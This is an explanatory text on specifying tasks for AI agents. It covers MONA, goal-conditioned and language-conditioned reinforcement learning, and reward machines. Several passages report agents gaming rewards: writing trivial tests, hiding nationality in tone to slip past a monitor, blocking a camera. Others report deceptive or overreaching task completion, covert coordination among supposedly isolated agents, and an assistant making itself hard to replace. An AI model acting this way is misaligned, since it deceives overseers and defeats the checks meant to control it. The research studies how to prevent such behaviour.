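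Evidence about current agents is harder to interpret. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that the agents care strongly about the task at hand, though a system with longer-term aims might also behave well until it had a better opportunity. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Anders thinks training will most likely produce systems that seek reward only within the episode, but he gives a moderate chance to systems that want reward beyond the episode and behave well during training to protect that goal from change.

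Developers also have to check that separate runs really are separate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another, and some of them risked failing their own task to help the group.

### One step of optimization with an overseer's foresight

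If short episodes limit what a system has reason to plan, a developer might want the shortest episode possible. The obvious drawback is an assistant that makes the quick fix every time. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the whole return that follows it. MONA credits it with only the immediate reward and one further number:

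R₁ + A₁

A₁ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but the estimate must not be based on the action's observed consequences. In practice, the agent works through a whole task. The training program then splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and updates the agent as if each step had been a complete episode.

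In the booking-site example, an overseer who understands code can see that a thorough fix will help later, and can add about 0.5 in approval to the fix's immediate reward of 0.8. The thorough fix then scores 1.3 and the quick one scores 1, so the assistant learns to prefer the thorough fix without ever getting credit for a later reward.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designer would not want, when no single step would have been enough. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both.

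In the first environment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the gap. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests that it had not written. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward and did better on the separate tests. (The experimenters had told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.)

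The second environment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The designers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

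The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the experimenters switched only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its performance. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results looked much the same, so the monitor seems to have had little effect on either agent.

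The third environment was a grid of 16 squares on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. It learned to do this when trained with a long horizon, but pushed in only one box, as intended, when trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

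### How good the approval has to be

The approval in that last result came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and real overseers are less reliable. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did worse. A longer horizon made up for some of the errors but also brought the agent closer to using the camera trick. Heath replaced the perfect approval with estimates from trained classifiers. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so the low figure may reflect the short training more than the use of learned approval.

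An overseer who tries to improve the approval by looking at results can undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the outcome. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality again determined who got a loan. An overseer who watched every task to its real end before approving the first step would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

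MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the stored answers. An assistant could still flatter the owner within a single reply, or mislead the overseer about the value of what it just did. Each step therefore has to be small enough for someone to judge properly, which becomes harder as agents can do more in one step. The method also removes only one reason for training to produce longer-term aims, and a model may acquire them anyway, as with the gold coins. Approval even rewards behaviour that looks ahead, because it depends on the overseer's predictions of where an action will lead. Carlsmith mentions such predictions as one way short episodes might produce a system that optimizes over long periods.

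How much performance MONA loses depends on what the overseer can foresee. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each new situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. It is unlikely to find a plan whose value surprises the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have discouraged it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

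### Help that looks ahead

The guesthouse owner wants an assistant that plans beyond the current message. If its developer trained it in month-long episodes and rewarded it for repeat bookings, it would have reason to make thorough fixes, keep good notes and watch for the supplier's email until Friday. It would also have reason to make itself hard to replace, or to nudge her towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Ending each episode at the reply removes much of the incentive for both kinds of planning, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

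Rewarding steps that an overseer approves of can restore some useful planning beyond the episode. On Monday, an overseer can see whether the assistant has set a reminder for Friday and reward that step immediately, without knowing whether the assistant will speak up on Friday. In much office work, anyone who knows the job can recognize sensible precautions in advance, so limiting an assistant to its overseer's foresight would do little harm. The limit would matter more for something like a six-month health plan, where the early steps may look no better than the alternatives, even to a doctor.

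Silver and Sutton would object to MONA because it depends on the prejudgement that their grounded rewards are meant to avoid. Move 37 supports their view, but it came from a game whose reward was exactly what the designers wanted. In the loan task, the measured outcome was a flawed stand-in for a fair decision, and the agent that pursued it most effectively was the one that discriminated. Repeat bookings are also a flawed stand-in, since a guest may return for a discount that the assistant promised but the owner can't afford.

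## One policy for many goals: goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, the designer chose one reward and used it in every episode. The guesthouse owner wants something different in almost every message, and nobody would train a new system for each one. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an input along with the state, so the same network can act differently in the same situation depending on the goal.

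### How the goal becomes an input

To train one policy that can take a hotel's linen cart to any room, the designer adds three things to the MDP. The *goal space* contains every goal the policy might receive, which in this case is every room. The *goal distribution*, p(g), determines how often each goal comes up in training. The *success test* returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. The reward also depends on the goal, and might be 0 when the cart is at the requested room and −1 at every other step.

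At the start of each episode, the training program draws a goal g from p(g) and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The best policy maximizes

J = E[R₁(g) + γR₂(g) + γ²R₃(g) + …]

Here R₁(g) is the first reward under goal g, and E is the average over goals drawn from p(g), over starting states and over all other randomness. Some researchers let any state serve as a goal, as in *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a goal covers only part of the state, such as the position of a robot or an object, and success means reaching a region around that goal.

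A goal-conditioned problem is still an MDP. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) treats the state and the goal together as one larger state. The cart then has a single task with a single reward, which is to reach the room given in the goal part of its larger state.

Which policy is best can depend on p(g). Suppose one policy reaches ground-floor rooms 95 per cent of the time and upstairs rooms 20 per cent of the time, while another reaches both 80 per cent of the time. If nine goals in ten are on the ground floor, the first policy is better, with a success rate of 87.5 per cent against 80. If half the goals are upstairs, its success rate falls to 57.5 per cent and the second policy is better. A policy that could represent any behaviour would act optimally for every goal, and p(g) would not matter as long as every goal had some chance of coming up. A real network has limited capacity, so it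 performs better on common goals than on rare ones.

### From changing goals to universal value functions

The idea goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which presented an algorithm for goals that change dynamically. The algorithm did better than Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment, and what it learned about one goal helped with others. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes *goals of achievement*, where the agent should reach a particular situation as soon as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning can express such a goal with a positive reward in that situation and zero everywhere else, because discounting favours arriving early. Kaelbling treated these goals separately because a specialized method learns them faster.

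The next steps concerned the *value function*, which gives the return an agent can expect from each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a 2011 system called Horde that learned many value functions in parallel, each with its own sub-agent. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced such collections with a *universal value function*, a single function, V(s, g), that takes both the state and the goal as inputs.

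Suppose the cart earns 1 on arrival and γ is 0.9. A room five steps away has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the room next to it, six steps away, has a value of about 0.53. Nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do. A network that has learned about the first room can therefore estimate the second room's value fairly well, even if nobody has ever sent the cart there.

### Learning from the goals an agent reaches by mistake

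An agent that earns a reward only at the goal learns nothing until it gets there, and in a large goal space it may never get there by chance. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to learn from failed attempts. They compare it to a hockey player who shoots wide of the net and learns that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

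Take a panel of four switches, all off, which can be written 0000. The agent's goal is 1110, and it has four flips. It tries the second switch, the fourth, the second again and then the first:

| Flip | Setting afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1110 | Reward if the goal is 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second switch | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| Fourth switch | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| Second switch | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
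| First switch | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

The agent has missed its goal, and it can't learn which flips were useful from a row of identical penalties. But it has reached 1001, so the training program stores the run twice, once with the original goal and once as if the goal had been 1001. From the second copy, the agent learns that flipping the first switch turns 0001 into 1001. It can then work backwards to find that the return is −1 from 0101, which is two flips from 1001, and −2 from 0100, which is three flips away.

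The run wasted two flips on the second switch, since 1001 is only two flips from 0000. The learning algorithm can drop this detour once it has seen a shorter route in other runs, because it looks for the best continuation from each setting. The algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Relabelling also assumes that the goal affects only the agent's actions, not how the environment responds.

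Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on panels of different sizes, with as many flips per episode as there were switches. A panel of 13 switches has 8,192 settings, so an agent that flips without regard to the target will hit it at most about once in 630 episodes. With 40 switches, the rate drops to about once in 27 billion. The standard algorithm DQN solved panels of only up to 13 switches by itself, but easily solved panels of up to 50 with hindsight replay.

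They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. Their learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in five out of five after they retrained it with small random errors added to its observations. Training on many goals also sped up learning when only one of them mattered. Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target failed on every task. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way reduced its reward.

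Relabelling directly teaches the agent only about goals it has reached. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that the agent must then generalize from those goals to the ones in p(g), and that it often explores too little to do so. They asked people which of two states was closer to the goal, and used the answers only to choose where the agent should explore next. Wrong answers could slow learning but did not change what counted as success.

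A simpler relative of the method copies each relabelled run as if an expert had produced it, so on the switch panel it would copy the pointless first flip. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, object that this approach also ignores the run's failure to reach its original goal. Their version trains on that failure too, using a learned estimate of how close the final state came to the intended one.

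### Where the method stands

Much recent work is *offline*, meaning that the learner gets a fixed collection of recorded runs and can't try anything out. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provided a common benchmark for this setting, with 85 datasets from eight types of environment. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) raised the best average score on OGBench's five hardest long tasks from 55 to 64.

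Their method uses the fact that values multiply along a route. If arrival pays 1, a goal eight steps away has a value of γ⁸, which is the value of the first four steps times the value of the last four. Jeon and Lee repeatedly cut recorded runs in half, learn the values of the shortest pieces first and then combine them. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of combining, whereas a method that works back one step at a time needs about a thousand. (A second part of the training joins pieces from different runs to find shortcuts.)

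With this method, a simulated humanoid reached its goal in a giant maze 93 per cent of the time. A robot arm succeeded only 5 per cent of the time on the hardest cube task, compared with 15 per cent for a method that also sets intermediate goals. The cube tasks are shorter than the maze, so length alone can't explain the low success rate. The multiplication also assumes that each action always has the same result, which is reasonable in a simulated maze but not in a task that depends on whether a supplier answers an email.

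In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) improved performance by using much deeper networks than the roughly two to five layers found in most work in this field. Their agents got no demonstrations and learned partly by distinguishing states that came later in the same run from states in other runs. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, and performance on some tasks improved further at depths up to 1,024.

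Better descriptions of the goal seem to help less than one might expect. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents in simulated mazes the exact distances between the goal and up to 256 landmarks. In six of nine comparisons, there was no clear difference between using these distances and using a learned description of the goal. Success barely changed even when the researchers corrupted the distances so badly that distant goals appeared in reverse order. But a finer encoding of the agent's own position raised success in one large maze from 32 to 84 per cent, so the description of the agent's position limited these agents more than the description of the goal. That may not carry over to an assistant, since the goal in a maze is an exact location and the owner's requests are seldom so precise.

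### Goals, tasks and rewards as inputs

The terms *multi-goal* and *multi-task* overlap in the literature. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, uses *multi-task* for problems that can differ in how the environment works as well as their rewards, while Torne and colleagues count goal-conditioned methods as multi-task. Murphy's distinction is useful here because relabelling depends on the environment working the same way for every goal. The cart can learn how to reach a room from a delivery that ended there by mistake, but the same system would learn nothing about chess from that delivery.

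A goal is also a very simple kind of reward, one that rewards some states and not others. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* aims to handle any reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a setting in which the agent trains before the reward is specified and must then act well for a new one without further training or planning, and with little computation. Goal-conditioned learning is the special case in which every reward is for reaching a goal.

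A full reward function assigns a number to every state, which is usually far too much to feed into a network. *Successor features* get round this by describing each step with a few measured quantities. For each policy, the agent learns how much of each quantity to expect in total. If the reward is a weighted sum of the quantities, the return is the same weighted sum of the totals. Suppose an assistant knows two ways to repair the booking site:

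| | Chance of removing the bug | Lines of code changed | Minutes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 1.0 | 200 | 5 |

If removing the bug adds 10 points, each changed line subtracts 0.01 and each minute offline subtracts 0.5, the small edit scores 8.8 and the rewrite 5.5. If only the bug matters, the rewrite scores 10 and the small edit 9. The owner can change the weights after training, and the assistant can immediately compare the two policies again. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that in the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the weights select a goal from a list.

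The weights can only refer to quantities that the agent tracked in training, so if it never tracked whether discount codes still work, no choice of weights can protect them. *Forward-backward representations* replace a hand-made list of such quantities with two summaries learned from recorded experience. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the first describes where a policy is likely to lead from a given situation, and the second describes the possible routes to a given state. When someone supplies a reward, the method averages the second summary over a sample of states, weighting each by its reward, and gives the result to the policy as its input.

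If both summaries are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward, according to a theorem restated in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026). In practice, the summaries are approximate, and their quality depends on how much of the environment the recorded experience covers. Someone must also still assign a reward to each state in the sample.

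### Wants of different shapes

Goal-conditioned learning is best at reaching a state. Whether it can also express the goal of *keeping* a state depends on how the designer measures success. Jeon and Lee reward the agent when it first reaches the goal and stop counting there, so a cart that entered the right room and kept rolling would still get the full reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for every step when it is not at the goal, and Wang and colleagues count how many of 1,000 steps it spends near the goal. Either of these two measures would suit a goal such as keeping a room at 20 degrees.

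Avoiding side effects is harder, because a goal often leaves most of the state unspecified. The robot arm's goal specified only the position of the box or puck, so the arm could have knocked over a glass without losing any reward. Making the entire state the goal would be too strict, because each new booking that arrived while the assistant repaired the site, for example, would count as a failure. The owner wants the assistant to avoid *unnecessary* changes, and identifying those requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The designer can penalize particular changes, such as minutes offline, but this turns the goal into a weighted reward and covers only the changes someone thought to list.

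How an agent reaches a goal can matter as much as whether it reaches it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 layers it learned to vault over a wall. The reward did not depend on how the humanoid moved. A designer who wants upright walking can add a record of past falls to the state and make success depend on that record. The same method works for any way of behaving that a rule can check.

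Some aims also can't be captured by any reward for individual states and actions. Bagatella and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always chooses it, and if the rewards are equal, every mixture of the two actions is as good as an even one. The owner would have this problem if she wanted her replies to guests to begin in different ways. Bagatella and colleagues solve it by training a family of partly random policies and searching among them. The designer could also add the recent replies to the state and reward variety directly.

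A request to lower the heating bill has no natural end point. A success test needs a threshold, say 10 per cent, and then gives no credit for saving 9 per cent and no extra credit for saving 15. An agent stuck at 9 per cent might leave the guests cold to reach 10. The designer could make the threshold part of the goal and let the owner choose it, but the owner may have hoped that the assistant would work out what was sensible. A weighted reward suits the request better, and zero-shot methods would let the owner set the weights after training, though she would still have to decide how to weigh savings against the guests' comfort.

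### A bug fix and a promise for Friday

Request (a), to fix the bug in the booking site, suits goal-conditioning well. The goal can be to pass the test with two simultaneous bookings. If the assistant has trained on many such tests, it may pass this one without having seen it before. Relabelling works too. An edit that fails to stop the double bookings might repair the calendar, and the training program can store it as a success for the goal of repairing the calendar. The program should leave out tests that the site passed before the edit, because an edit that changed nothing would otherwise count as a success.

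Relabelling is riskier when the record includes the owner's reaction, because a person's response, unlike a switch's, depends on what the agent was aiming at. Suppose the owner asks for an apology to a guest, but the assistant drafts a firm refusal and she writes back in annoyance. If the training program relabels this run as a successful refusal, the assistant may learn that she dislikes refusals even when she asks for them.

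Request (d), to tell her if the supplier has not answered by Friday, can also be a goal. The assistant passes the test on Friday evening if the supplier has written and it has kept quiet, or if the supplier has not written and it has told her. But if suppliers answer on time in nine weeks out of ten, an assistant that never checks the mail and says nothing will pass 90 per cent of the time. The designer would have to make late suppliers common in training for checking the mail to matter much.

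A harder problem is that the goal usually stays fixed for the whole episode, while the owner will send other requests before Friday and may cancel this one on Wednesday. Since the goal is just part of a larger state, the designer can replace it with a list of open requests that changes as messages arrive. But p(g) must then be a distribution over whole weeks of requests, additions and cancellations.

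With goal-conditioning, the designer no longer has to decide before training which goal the system will pursue. She still has to choose the goal space, the goal distribution p(g) and the success test, and she usually allows one goal per episode. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with a robot on a distant planet, for which nobody can list all the worthwhile goals before launch, but their training procedure still begins by drawing a goal from a fixed distribution. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) mentions agents that generate their own goals, but these too need a way to represent a goal and to tell whether they have reached it. For the guesthouse, someone must have anticipated the kinds of things the owner might ask for, even if nobody knew which she would want on a given day.

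## Language as the specification of a task

The guesthouse owner states her goals in sentences. An *instruction-conditioned policy* is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a sentence in a natural or formal language.

Because words combine, a small vocabulary covers many tasks. Six item names and twenty room numbers give the linen cart 120 instructions of the form "take the towels to room 4". A policy that has learned what each word contributes may carry sheets to room 9 even if that instruction never appeared in training.

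But a sentence that describes a task doesn't supply a test for whether the agent has succeeded. A program can check whether the cart has reached room 4 just by comparing two positions. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives a harder example, "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Many arrangements satisfy this instruction, in different places and orientations and with the blue blocks anywhere. Training therefore needs a way to decide whether the blocks form one of them. Hindsight relabelling also gets harder, because someone has to put into words what the agent did by mistake.

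### From parsed commands to learned ones

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates *language-conditional* problems, where language is part of the task, from *language-assisted* ones, where it only makes learning easier. "Go to the door on the far side of the room" sets a goal, while "Scorpions are fast" is a fact that could help an agent with almost any goal in an environment with scorpions. Instructions can describe the actions to take, the state to reach or a whole way of behaving.

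Early systems parsed each instruction into a formal language and matched it to a list of objects and their relations. Later ones encoded the instruction and the observation as numbers and trained a network to act on both. For sequences of instructions, some researchers trained a separate small policy for each known command, while others trained a single policy that took the current instruction as input. One group enabled such a policy to follow unseen commands by training the numerical codes to preserve analogies, so that "visit X" relates to "visit Y" as "pick up X" relates to "pick up Y". In 2019, most of this work still used artificial sentences built from templates, partly because reinforcement learning needed many attempts.

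A programmer often wrote the success test too. This is easy for "go to the red hat", since the simulator tracks the hat. A test that covers every instruction in a richer language has to interpret that language, which for ordinary English would require understanding English.

### A judge that learns from examples

Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the hand-written interpreter with a second network, the *reward model*, in a method they called AGILE ("Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples"). The method starts from a collection of instructions, each paired with a *goal state*, which is a picture of the world after the instruction has been carried out. It doesn't require demonstrations of the actions that lead to that state.

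For an instruction c and a state s, the reward model computes D(c, s), an estimate of the probability that s satisfies c. The two networks then learn together:

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts. At each step it earns 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
2. The training program stores the states that the policy visits, along with the instruction.
3. The reward model learns to give high values to the example pairs and low values to the stored ones. Its penalty is −log D(c, s) for an example and −log(1 − D(c, s)) for a stored pair, so a value of 0.9 costs about 0.1 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

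Early in training, nearly everything the policy does is wrong, so treating its states as failures is accurate. As the policy improves, more of those states satisfy the instruction, and the reward model would learn to reject correct work if all of them were still labelled failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the stored states by D(c, s) and, in their best runs, used only the lowest quarter as failures. When they used more, performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The drawback is that the filter also excludes wrong states that the reward model rates highly.

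Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a grid world where the agent can walk around, pick up coloured blocks and put them down. One set of tasks had 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. For comparison, they also programmed the true test of whether an instruction had been carried out. The AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes without access to that test. An agent trained on the true test reached 99.9 per cent, but only when it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra training, it learned more slowly than the AGILE agent. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the reward model's early errors helped, because rewarding some failed attempts gives an untrained agent something to learn from.

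The agent did as well on the tenth of the instructions held out from training as on the rest. But it needed many examples. It reached 60 per cent with 8,000, and the best results took more than 100,000.

The reward model also remained useful when the environment changed. After the experimenters made red squares immovable, success on the affected instructions fell from 98 to 52 per cent. Further training with the old reward model, and no new examples, raised it to 69.3 per cent. The old model still applied because "north of" meant the same thing, even though the agent had to achieve it in different ways.

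They wrote no test for the other set of tasks, which involved making shapes out of blocks. The 36 instructions together had 390 million correct goal states, and the reward model was trained on 100,000 examples, or about one in 3,900. People inspected the final state of 200 episodes and judged 58 per cent correct. The figure was 92 per cent with four blocks on the grid but 24 per cent with eight, mostly because blocks of the other colour got in the way.

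With AGILE, a programmer therefore doesn't have to define an L in code, but people still decide what counts as one when they choose the examples. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that they chose arbitrarily to make "north of" mean immediately adjacent, and the reward model learned that meaning from the goal states. It would have learned a different meaning from examples chosen by someone who used the phrase more loosely. For request (b), the draft reply to a complaint, the natural examples would be complaints paired with replies that the owner had approved, and she is unlikely to have 100,000 of them.

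### Specifications with exact truth conditions

In a formal language, fixed rules determine whether a statement is true. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, makes statements about sequences of events. It combines basic symbols with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as *eventually*, *always*, *next* and *until*. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, translate the instruction "read the meter and check for rust on the valve" as:

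eventually (read meter and eventually check valve)

Once the robot has read the meter, the training program shortens the formula to "eventually check valve". The reward is 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 if the robot violates it and 0 otherwise. The formula is stricter than the English instruction, since a robot that checks the valve first must check it again after reading the meter.

A *reward machine* sets out the same kind of task as a small table of stages. Request (d), to tell the owner if the supplier has not answered by Friday, might become:

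| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The supplier answers or the owner cancels | Finished | 0 |
| Waiting | Friday begins | Due | 0 |
| Due | The assistant tells the owner | Finished | 1 |
| Due | Friday ends | Finished | −1 |

The reward for speaking up depends on what happened earlier in the week, so the state has to include the current stage. The assistant then doesn't need to remember the whole week.

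Whoever writes the table also has to settle matters that the owner left open. In this version, "by Friday" means before Friday begins, so an answer on Friday morning is too late. The table does not specify whether an automatic out-of-office reply counts as an answer. Logic makes the connections between symbols exact, but each symbol still needs a link to the world. Hatanaka and colleagues found that one fixed link was too rigid even for "inspect piping" in a robot's task, because a rough look is enough on a routine round but an emergency calls for a precise one. They made the standard of inspection another input to the policy.

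Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, learned the links between symbols and the environment from data, and used logic to combine the symbols into tasks. Their grid world had five symbols, for red, green, blue, triangle and circle. A classifier learned to recognize each one from recorded runs labelled at every step. Anyone could then write a reward machine using these symbols, and the agent would practise the task while computing its own rewards.

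Li and colleagues added hints about progress to help with long tasks. From the recorded runs, they learned two value functions for each of the five symbols, one for making it true and one for making it false. The value of "red and triangle" is roughly the lower of the two separate values, and the value of "red or triangle" is roughly the higher. The estimate for "red and triangle" can be wrong, because a red circle and a blue triangle may both be close when a red triangle is far away. But learning a value function for every condition would be impractical, since five symbols can form about 4.3 billion logically different conditions.

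The agent learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order in every test episode. On a version that rewarded repeating the loop, it scored 5.36, while the best recorded run had scored 3. In a robot simulation, it learned to pick up three boxes in sequence, although no recorded run involved more than one box. Li and colleagues also tried a network that predicted the rewards for whole tasks directly. In the robot simulation, the agent trained with this network scored high on the network's predictions but almost nothing on the true test. AGILE's reward model is less vulnerable to this problem because it keeps learning from the policy's current behavior.

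The owner will not write reward machines, so something would have to translate her English. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) measures a translator by how often its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended, and warns that a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, reports that GPT-4o, an older model, took "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found newer models accurate enough to be useful in practice, though they still left things out. Given a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen, they often formalized only one half.

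Sometimes an English sentence has no single right translation into a logical formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) examines sentences whose grammar permits several formulas. ChatGPT found every reading of three of the study's five test sentences, four of the five readings of another, and neither of the two readings of the last. Even a complete list of readings would not identify the one the speaker meant.

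### Telling one instruction from another

*DAIL* ("Distributional Aligned Learning"; Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean that an agent confuses instructions because it has seen too few examples of each. In a small test, each instruction was a number that was assigned at random to one of ten places in a maze. The agent learned from 1,024 recorded runs. It did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success fell sharply as more were added, up to 512, which left about two runs for each. Doubling the size of the network did not prevent the decline.

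DAIL makes two changes. First, it estimates the probability of each possible return from an action, while ordinary methods estimate only the average. If an action always earns 0.5 under one instruction, and earns 0 or 1 with equal chance under another, its average return is the same under both instructions but the distribution differs. Second, DAIL trains the network to match each recorded run with its own instruction and separate it from other instructions.

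In BabyAI, a grid world with about 6,000 tasks, DAIL succeeded on 81.7 per cent of tasks outside the training set, compared with 74.1 per cent for the best alternative. On the hardest group of tasks, putting one object next to another, it raised success from 27.6 to 49.1 per cent. Either change alone helped, but less than both together. On ALFRED, a benchmark of human-written directions in simulated homes, DAIL improved results on new examples from 52.0 to 56.8 per cent.

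Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, worked on the opposite problem, in which many sentences express the same task. "Get me a drink" and "Can you take the beverage to me?" should lead to the same behaviour. Their system translates each phrasing into the system's own compact code before passing it to the policy, which raised success by 13.4 per cent.

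Neither method would help much with request (c), "Do the same for the others". Xie and colleagues assume that each instruction specifies exactly one task, but this one specifies a different task each time the owner writes it. An agent could distinguish it perfectly from every other instruction without knowing which guests she means.

### Does a description settle the task?

Some philosophers think language largely removes the difficulty of specifying tasks. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss *language agents*, programs that store their goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to reason about them. They describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over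 instead. They argue that a language agent could simply be told to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and that its language model would distinguish stacking from flipping.

Spelled out as a general solution, the argument needs three premises:

1. Any task can be described in words.
2. The system grasps the description.
3. The description settles what counts as success.

Request (c) supports the claim that words are enough. The owner could have written, "Draft replies to the four remaining complaints in the tone of my edited version, offer the same discount, and don't send them." She wrote six words because that was quicker. Request (b) is harder to specify, because she may not know what she wants until she has read a draft. She has to make the request on Monday, but she might not be able to fully describe the reply she will approve until Thursday.

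Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tested the same claim with a parable in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair tries to get his mother out of a burning building using a device that makes any outcome he specifies more likely. He asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description of everything the man cares about exists, but concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

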